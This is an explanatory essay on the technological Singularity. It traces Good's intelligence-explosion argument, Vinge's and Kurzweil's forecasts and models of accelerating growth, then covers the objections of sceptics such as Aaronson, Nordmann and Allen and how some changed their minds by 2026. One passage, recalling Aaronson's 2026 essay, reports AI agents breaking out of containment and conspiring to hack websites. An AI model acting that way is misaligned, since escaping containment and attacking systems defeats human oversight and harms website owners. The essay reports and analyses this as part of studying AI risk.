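# Why many scientists doubt the technological Singularity, and the arguments for and against it

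## What the Singularity claim says

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical short period in which machines smarter than people drive technology to change faster than anyone can foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, as 1 divided by x does when x shrinks to zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, when he recalled talking with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

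For decades the idea appeared mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher who took it seriously, regretted in *The Singularity* that academics had mostly ignored it, and suspected they did so because it seemed speculative. The idea is no longer marginal, and in December 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), the *Newsweek* report of his remark, pointed out that the word still has no agreed threshold or set date.

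### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good developed the central argument over several years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, observed that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how the first such machine might come about. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but making it a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

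Most later writers quote the version that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave in a few sentences. Step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
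4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now means an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mechanism is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Some writers, including Sanders, use that term only for a process with no human input. Others also use it for the stage at which people and machines share the work.

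There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine might be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers argues that if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it can be no better than the best machine people are able to design. Since it is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the next machine. The argument assumes that a more intelligent machine is always better at designing intelligence, and a good part of the later dispute is about that assumption.

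Chalmers also restated the argument as three premises, so that critics can see exactly what they could deny. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that no disaster, ban or loss of interest gets in the way. His time limits are loose, allowing "centuries" for human-level AI to arrive and "decades" for each later step. He also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which not everybody accepts.

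Even with all this in place, an endless series of better machines may not amount to an explosion, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) gives a simple example in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. If the first gain is half the starting level, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 2. Such a machine could improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence. Good's steps therefore imply that machines would keep improving, but don't establish by how much or how fast.

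### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993), a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, considered what the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good described would do to human foresight. He compared the change with the rise of humans among the animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between them and us, and they would build their own successors in less and less time. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because when they extrapolated carefully, they ran into a future they could not describe.

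Besides computers that wake up, his routes to greater-than-human intelligence included large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Judging largely from the steady improvement of hardware, he did not expect such intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people believed, the runaway would never start. Hardware progress would instead level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of chip design.

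The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from long-run trends. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) claims that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so its rate of progress itself grows exponentially. In his account, when one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, reaches its limits, a new one takes over and the overall growth continues. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

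Kurzweil assumed that the overall rate of progress doubles each decade. From this he derived his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, the third as 80 and so on, the ten decades add up to 20,460 years.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil set the date at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. The research group AI Impacts reconstructs his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year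 on computation, it buys a billion times that amount. But on the same figures, each year's new hardware would already match all of humanity in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts saw no clear reason why the Singularity should wait until the hardware was a billion times more powerful than that. The calculation also counts only hardware, while Chalmers thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he expects people to be able to connect their brains directly to AI by then.

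Vinge's and Kurzweil's claims are hard to reconcile, because people can forecast technology a long way ahead if it follows smooth curves, but not if minds beyond ours take over. For this reason, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools: "accelerating change", "event horizon" and "intelligence explosion". Chalmers links these with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively, and takes Good's feedback loop to be the core meaning of "Singularity".

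### Three claims in one word

Popular accounts of the Singularity usually bundle together three claims that need separate evidence:

- AI will improve AI at an accelerating rate.
- Far smarter AI will quickly transform the rest of science and technology.
- All this will happen soon.

Good's steps concern only the acceleration of AI and contain no date. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Both guesses were wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on them. *The End Is A.I*, an essay in the American magazine Popular Science, cited similar failed predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 his colleague Marvin Minsky predicted human-level AI within three to eight years. The essay concluded that belief in the Singularity is a kind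 of faith. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI research would speed up once machines could do it.

Good made the further claim, without much argument, that smarter AI would speed up science. He expected medicine and other pressing fields to make "giant strides every month". An editor of the volume in which he wrote this added that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. Altman's podcast forecasts, as Sanders reports them, include nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. These are also predictions about engineering and medicine, which require people to build things and test drugs.

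So a person can accept one of the claims and reject another. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016 but denied that its intelligence would undergo runaway growth. Chalmers found such growth plausible, but in 2010 he did not expect even human-level AI within three decades.

Critics, too, have focused on different claims. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued mostly about how soon the Singularity might come. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, and the AI researcher François Chollet doubt that AI can improve itself at an explosive pace, as does the philosopher Thorstad (2024) in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, doubts that intelligence can do science by thinking alone. A good objection to one of the three claims may not weaken the other two.

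### Four kinds of growth

"Accelerating" can mean several things. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a limit.

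The usual reason for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last is a thought experiment that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines do the designing. After one doubling, the machines run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two years of work after that take six months.

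Growth starts a little faster in the table below. Four quantities begin at 1 and reach about 2 after a year. The exponential one always takes 12 months to double. The hyperbolic one first doubles in 12 months, and its doubling time then halves each time, to 6 months, 3, 1.5 and so on. The logistic one has a limit of 100.

| Months | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
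| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 22.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 48 | 5 | 16 | – | 14 |
| 120 | 11 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

In the hyperbolic column, the first four doublings take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months, which leaves 1.5 months before month 24. The next doubling takes half of that time, and each later one takes half of what remains, so infinitely many doublings all happen before month 24. The formula is 24/(24 − t), with t in months, and it has no value when t is 24. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The exponential column has no singularity because it is finite on every date.

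Physical law limits how fast and how capable a computer can become, so no real machine will reach infinity. In practice, exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how soon they reach large numbers. Ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand, take ten years in the exponential column and just under 24 months in the hyperbolic one. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold before month 18. Not every believer assumes hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil said explicitly that his growth rates stay finite and that the break in history only looks like a break to people with present-day minds. Nobody has a natural unit for intelligence, so the shape of the curve also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

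For two years the exponential and logistic columns are nearly the same. At month 24 they differ by 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide, but at month 120 the exponential value is eleven times the logistic one. A limit slows growth in proportion to the fraction of the limit already reached, so at 2 or 3 per cent the effect is small. With a limit of 10,000 instead of 100, the gap at month 24 would be about 0.03 per cent. Early data therefore fit both curves and carry almost no information about where the limit is. Predicting the later course requires knowing what drives the growth and what might stop it.

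Thorstad uses world population to show how extrapolating from rapid growth can go wrong. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, perhaps hyperbolically for part of that time, and in a well-known 1960 model it reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Kurzweil's answer to the flattening of S-curves is that, under his law, a new method starts its own curve as growth from the old one slows. He later used this argument against Allen.

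### The version now under debate

Much of the current argument concerns a narrower form of Good's explosion and the role of compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also describes two broader kinds, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology and another that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first. The software feedback loop also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

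If the hardware stays fixed, the claim is more alarming because nobody would have to wait for new factories, but it is also easier to doubt because all the additional AI researchers would have to share the same computers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think the loop could still run away. They examine two bottlenecks, slow steps that limit the whole process however fast the rest becomes: training a system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often uses a great deal of compute. They think developers could find ways around both. Whether each round of improvement then makes the next one come faster depends on how many further gains a given increase in research effort produces, a quantity economists have tried to put into an equation.

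The strongest general reason to expect an intelligence explosion is that AI research is intellectual work, so a machine able to do it would help build its successor. Against this, the strongest general argument is that good ideas tend to get harder to find. Thorstad gives the example of computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 and only enormous increases in labour and capital kept progress steady.

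## Aaronson and Nordmann, 2008: why scientists dismissed the idea

In 2008 almost no good academics were studying the Singularity. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Aaronson on Singularity*, said this was mainly because most academics thought the subject much too silly. He was answering *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), a blog essay by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had just read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and thought it deserved a proper response. That June, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), a harsher article by Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt. Together, Aaronson and Nordmann gave most of the usual reasons for dismissing the idea.

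### Aaronson's five reasons

Aaronson wrote that superhuman machines were compatible with all known laws of physics and might even come about if humans survived long enough. He also shared Kurzweil's ethics, and would have granted rights to machines that asked for them with originality, humour and wit. But he disagreed that the Singularity was "near", which he took to mean before 2045, or even before 2300. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

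Aaronson's first and most important reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions. Theorists like him are used to problems that they can state exactly but have no idea how to solve. The best known is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Easier questions on the way to P versus NP were still open, so Aaronson did not spend his time on P versus NP itself, and he felt the same about human-level AI. Mathematicians did eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the best of their predecessors could not usefully estimate how far away the proofs were.

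That is a good argument against Kurzweil's date but a poor one for "centuries", because someone who can't tell how far away a goal is doesn't know that it is far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in a comment under the essay. He agreed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was useless for timing AI. But he wrote that AI will feel very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, and that Aaronson was mistaking that feeling for knowledge. Heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years away.

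The second reason concerned distant forecasts in general. Aaronson could not name a discovery that would make uploading a brain to a computer look like a foolish aim. But he argued that the absence of a known counterargument is weaker evidence the further ahead one looks, since there is more time for somebody to discover one. He applied the same caution to his own field and never took it for granted that anyone could build a quantum computer. This argument works only if the goal is far off, which was the matter in dispute. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, also thought it fit poorly with the guess of "centuries or millennia". If distant goals usually turn out to be the wrong goals, it is odd to predict that people will work towards the same one for millennia. Vassar could think of essentially no human project that had done so.

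Third, Aaronson appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work at which they are relatively best. He saw little worth saying about the Singularity because so little was known about it, and others were already saying it well. He thought it fine for a few people to devote their lives to the subject, just as a few should worry about asteroid collisions, but their efforts reduced the need for his. This is a sensible way to choose a career, but it has no bearing on whether a Singularity will happen or an asteroid will hit.

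The fourth reason was the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to reason about one's place in history. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the very first humans, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But if civilisations usually grow until they destroy themselves, living now is unremarkable, because most people who ever live do so shortly before the end. Aaronson knew the rebuttals and kept only "a certain check on futurian optimism". An early catastrophe would prevent a Singularity, but Chalmers's premises already exclude disasters, so the Doomsday Argument is not an objection to the mechanism of an intelligence explosion.

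His fifth reason was his own experience of AI research. At twelve he tried to write a program that could converse like a person, and he got stuck on the part that had to understand the question. At Cornell he studied with the AI researcher Bart Selman and programmed a team of football-playing robots, but he learned much more about passing a ball than about intelligence. He came away thinking the field was exciting but had a long way to go. He argued that a field can make steady progress without being on track to reach its final goal within our lifetimes. That is true of science in general, but a personal impression of AI around the year 2000 was weak evidence for his guess that the Singularity was centuries away.

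Aaronson also argued against Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals. Some simple machines, called finite automata, cannot do everything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. But machines do not keep gaining abilities in this way, because past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower. So a mind that ran at ten thousand times our speed would be impressive, but people could still understand its history "by playing it in extreme slow motion". The mathematics is right, but Aaronson's argument leaves out how long the simulation takes. At a ten-thousandth of the speed, a person would need about 82 years to follow three days of events, so Vinge's loss of foresight would still occur in practice.

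### Hanson's reply

Hanson conceded most of this. He agreed that programming an AI by hand looked very hard and far off, that people would be able to understand AIs, and that AIs would not necessarily end poverty or despotism. He also agreed that most economists saw steady, modest growth instead of Kurzweil's acceleration.

Hanson's main objection was that Aaronson had confused what should happen with what will. Aaronson ended his essay by suggesting that humanity bring the Enlightenment to the 98 per cent of the world that had missed it before trying to upload anyone's brain. Hanson replied that nobody gets to choose the order, and that the sensible aim was to avoid being taken by surprise. He expected machine intelligence to come from whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail that the copy works. He thought this was likely within about half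 a century, wanted forecasts of poverty, population and government to account for it, and believed it deserved more attention than global warming.

Hanson also denied that ignorance was a reason to leave the subject alone, since study can reduce ignorance. His example of brain emulation has held up less well than this general point, because engineers got capable AI by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, long before anyone could emulate a human brain.

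### Nordmann on extrapolation

While Aaronson mostly argued from what we don't know, Nordmann argued that the Singularity's supporters had misread the past. He first denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the information age and reproductive medicine. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to capitalism's new markets and finer division of labour, and refused to equate that rise with technical progress.

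One reader of the article agreed at first, but then tried to list what had changed since about 1957 and came up with dozens of items, including pacemakers, brain scanners, satellites and the web. How much seems to have changed depends heavily on who draws up the list, and neither Nordmann nor his reader measured a rate of progress.

Nordmann's second argument is better. He wrote that even if technology had accelerated, predicting the Singularity would still mean extending an old pattern into the future. His example was devices that let people send signals from the brain to a computer. In 2002 users could transmit 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could transmit 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts said that if progress continued at that rate, the brain would communicate with computers as fast as speech by 2020.

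The arithmetic shows that two measurements can support only limited conclusions. Speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 7,200 bits a minute, using Nordmann's figures of six characters per word and eight bits per character.

| What stays constant after 2006 | Bits per minute in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The number of bits gained each year | 173 |
| The time the rate takes to double (11 months) | about 1.4 million |
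| For comparison: ordinary speech | about 7,200 |

Both rules fit the two measurements perfectly, but their forecasts for 2020 differ by a factor of about 8,000. One is far slower than speech and the other is 200 times too fast. To reach the speed of speech in 2020, the rate would have to double about every 22 months, which is close to the pace of Moore's law and only half as fast as the trend from 2002 to 2006. That similarity to Moore's law fits Nordmann's complaint that believers apply the growth curve of computer chips to biology and the mind.

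More measurements would have narrowed the range, but the argument would still have been flawed because the trend doesn't show what might stop it. Users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which made the procedure far more tedious than talking. To remove that burden, scientists would need to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes, and faster electronics would not provide that knowledge. Nordmann also extended the curve past the date its supporters had chosen, joking that soon after 2020 the computer would be transmitting our thoughts before we had them.

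He found the same mistake in medicine, where some people inferred that doctors would soon detect diseases years in advance because a "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from one drop of blood. But doctors already had more data than they could use, and better diagnosis depended on progress in pathology and physiology. Moore's law held partly because chip manufacturers adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to keep to it, whereas nobody had made such a plan for the brain.

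All this counts heavily against Kurzweil's method but hardly affects Good's. Nordmann mentioned in only one sentence that the machines were supposed to perfect themselves. The reader with the long list also noticed this gap. He wrote that past acceleration would only be supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether anyone could build a self-improving AI.

### Which objections bear on the truth

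Some of the sceptics' objections are about evidence. They say the curves rest on weak extrapolation, the claim is vague, and earlier predicted dates have passed without a Singularity. Their other objections are about the people who believe in it.

Good objections to the evidence can change how likely the claim is, though usually by less than the sceptics suggest. Showing that a curve proves nothing removes a reason to believe the claim without providing evidence against it. A vague claim is hard to test until someone makes it precise. In the discussion under Aaronson's essay, one commenter complained that Kurzweil plotted exponential growth and then announced a singularity, which exponential growth never reaches. Aaronson defended the word, arguing that if history consists of exponential bursts, each shorter than the last, a literal singularity might follow. He thought Kurzweil was wrong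 on substance because he was too optimistic.

In the *New York Times* article *When Is the Singularity?*, Markoff (2016) recalled two early predictions that failed. In 1958 the newspaper reported that the US Navy would have a "thinking machine" in about a year for $100,000. In the early 1960s John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence, told his Pentagon funders that building a machine with human-level intelligence would take a decade. Like Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions, these are mainly a reason to doubt the next confident date.

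The best-known objection to believers in the Singularity is that they resemble a religious movement. Aaronson wrote of "the Singulatarian religion" and used the nickname "Rapture of the Nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Nordmann described uploaded minds living on in "a virtual paradise". Critics also notice that the promised date tends to fall within the believer's lifetime. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, and according to Aaronson he was taking hundreds of dietary supplements a day to live that long. A commenter on Hanson's post thought immortality was no more likely to arrive in our lifetimes than in that of Juan Ponce de León, the explorer who, according to legend, searched for the fountain of youth.

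A motive like this is a fair reason to discount what someone says. If the only reason to expect the Singularity in 2045 is that Kurzweil predicts it, it matters a great deal that he badly wants it to be true. But anyone can check the steps of Good's argument without trusting Good, so his hopes are irrelevant. People have also wanted cures for diseases, and some of the cures worked. The resemblance to religion therefore cannot show that the claim is false.

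The same rule applies to the sceptics. The commenter who mentioned Ponce de León also suspected that Aaronson had started with an emotional wish for the Singularity not to happen yet, then collected unconnected reasons for it. Even if he had, readers would still have to judge each reason on its merits.

### How opinion among AI researchers moved

AI researchers formally expressed their scepticism in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Selman, Aaronson's former teacher. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Most of them met in California in February 2009.

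That August, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about a coming singularity. The group that dealt with these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report doesn't argue that these outcomes are unlikely, though it does mention that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some members wanted more research on what "intelligence explosion" meant and on how likely different versions of it were.

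The mood changed within about five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers thought that progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Deep learning had made this possible. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had moved away from neural networks.

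In 2016 Markoff wrote that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion, but he cited no survey. Researchers have since surveyed their colleagues more carefully, and the answers depend on how the question is worded.

In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI quickly developing more advanced AI, which does the same even faster and better, until capabilities grow explosively "beyond our comprehension". This definition combines Good's feedback loop with Vinge's idea that humans would no longer understand the result. A researcher with Aaronson's views on computation could accept the feedback loop but would have to reject the definition because it also includes Vinge's idea.

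The surveys by Katja Grace and her colleagues used a more measurable outcome. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then asked how likely technological progress was to become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that the median researcher in the survey published in 2024 put the chance of explosive growth two years after that point at 20 per cent. Answers to such questions had stayed fairly stable since the first survey. Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the first survey took place in 2016 and had 352 respondents.

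A median of 20 per cent is compatible with Markoff's impression, since most researchers thought explosive growth less likely than not. It is hard to reconcile with the panel's advice to reassure the public, because few people would call a one-in-five chance of such a large event negligible. Researchers were also estimating what would happen after machines outperform people at everything, so the figure doesn't show when they expect that to happen. And because the question was about technology as a whole, someone who expects AI research to speed up but medicine and engineering to lag would give a low answer.

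In 2009 Horvitz's panel wanted to inform the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, but Horvitz has since urged governments to prepare for one. In September 2026 he and 21 others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, put their names to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They argue that preparing should be an urgent priority, though they call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they do not say that an explosion will happen. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another member of the 2009 panel, also signed. Two members out of 25 do not show that the whole panel has changed its mind, and people who sign a warning are not a random sample of their field.

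### Aaronson's change of mind

Aaronson revised his view over several years, and more openly than most. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he repeated that superhuman AI might plausibly take thousands of years. By 2022 he was writing that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", in a comment reproduced in the blog post *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022). He recalled that Kurzweil's thesis, that human-level AI would follow once computers matched the brain's processing power, had struck him as one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He used to explain that computing cycles were not "magical pixie dust" and that somebody would have to spend centuries or more finding out what to do with them. As Selman points out in his slides, the basic method already existed and mostly needed the cycles.

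A year later, in *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson (2023) worked out where his reasoning had gone wrong, but he still knew of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. Yudkowsky had not foreseen it either. He expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but progress came from making neural networks larger. Kurzweil had come closest, but his dates were so precise that his method could hardly have been sound.

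Aaronson did blame himself for how he had assigned the burden of proof. He had believed that "it might take thousands of years" expressed complete uncertainty, but in practice he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted a dramatic change, not from those who predicted that it wouldn't happen. He concluded that ignorance is no excuse for assuming that everything will stay roughly the same. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same criticism in his 2008 comment.

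The AI researcher Peter Norvig described a related difficulty under the 2023 essay. Some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to him to rest on little more than the habit of drawing exponential curves. Yet many of Kurzweil's earlier predictions had proved more accurate than Norvig's own, and over time Norvig had come to lean towards Kurzweil.

In September 2026, Aaronson went much further in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to name the signs that would make them panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even ones with a million-dollar prize. He wrote that those signs had now appeared, so an honest sceptic of 2006 ought to revise their view. He declared that the Singularity had already started, if very unevenly, and that Yudkowsky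 had been right and he had been wrong about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

He also returned to the comparison with religion, granting that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic faith and that Yudkowsky seems like a messianic prophet. But he wrote that people now have to believe "only in the front-page news", rather than in arguments and extrapolations. He likened this to being asked to accept Christ only after the Second Coming.

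That is a good reply to anyone who still thinks the believers' tone settles the matter, but it is less conclusive about the Singularity itself. The news Aaronson cites shows that AI has become very capable far sooner than he expected, which refutes his guess of centuries or millennia. It does not show how much AI is speeding up its own improvement. It also does not include the things Kurzweil promised for 2045, such as uploaded brains and eternal life, which Aaronson was doubting when he wrote that the Singularity was far. His test is whether the news would have looked to him, twenty years ago, like the start of a Singularity. This keeps him from changing his standard in hindsight, but it depends on what he imagined then.

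Aaronson had therefore already given up his old forecast by the time he wrote *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) on 7 October. OpenAI had just released 372 mathematical results by AI, including a proof of a conjecture that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her. He wrote that the day of the release was surely one of the biggest in mathematical history, but that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results so far. In 2008 he had taken the great open problems of mathematics as his model of how hard AI would be, and now AI was solving such problems. On 26 November he added that the past week had looked and felt much as he had always imagined the beginning of an AI Singularity, a remark that Alvy (2026) translated into Spanish in *Singulari-ya*.

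### Scoring the sceptics

One man's change of mind may only show that his own guess was bad, so it helps to compare other people's forecasts with results. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay on the blog *Conspicuous Cognition*, Williams (2026) thinks the record favours the believers on capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, Williams thinks a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about how AI would develop up to 2026, has held up well. Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a later scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year.

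These forecasts concerned what AI would be able to do within three to five years. They suggest that caution was a poor guide to the speed of AI progress. They cannot show whether that progress will speed itself up, because steady but faster-than-expected progress would produce the same errors.

Williams nevertheless defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and does not assume that the human mind has mysterious abilities no machine could copy, but he doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world shortly afterwards.

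Williams points out that each of those predictions combines a direction with a speed and a scale. The best sceptical arguments challenge the speed and the scale. Self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence patchier and the effects on society more gradual than believers expect. These arguments do not show that the direction is wrong. Aaronson's 2008 essay was mostly about speed, since he accepted that superhuman AI was possible.

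Williams first argues that extraordinary events are rare, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Aaronson had relied on a similar principle in 2008, but later decided that he had applied it to only one side. Williams guards against that mistake by admitting that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive. He concludes that responsible sceptics must therefore allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

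## Allen against Kurzweil, 2011: does growing complexity slow science down?

Aaronson thought human-level AI was far off because nobody knew how to build it. In October 2011 Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a reason why people would be slow to learn how. Their essay in *MIT Technology Review*, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011), disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. They thought a Singularity might one day occur but would be "a very long time coming". Their argument centred on the brain, and Allen had also founded a research institute in Seattle to study it.

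### Software, brains and birds

Allen and Greaves began with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. They pointed out that it is not a law of physics but a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones, and such claims hold until they stop holding. Much of the curve's shape also comes from assuming an endless supply of more powerful computers. A faster computer runs today's programs faster without making them any smarter, so human-level AI needs new software as well as new hardware. In a reconstruction of the essay, AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, there are three ways to get that software:

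1. Understand the brain in scientific detail and write programs that work on the same principles.
2. Copy a brain.
3. Build something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

Allen and Greaves did not expect scientists to understand the brain in detail by 2045. Kurzweil's schedule needed a massive acceleration in neuroscience, but discoveries there arrive irregularly, with unpredictable insights interrupting years of slow laboratory work. They also thought that the work gets harder as it goes on, an effect they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands them all. In the brain, they wrote, evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually,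 and closer study keeps revealing more variation.

They argued that copying a brain's structure would not be enough, because even a perfect scan would leave out what the parts do. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with simulating how a bird flies in various conditions. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would show where each muscle attaches, but not when or how hard it pulls, or how the feathers bend in a gust. To make the simulated bird fly, a programmer would also need to know how all the parts work together.

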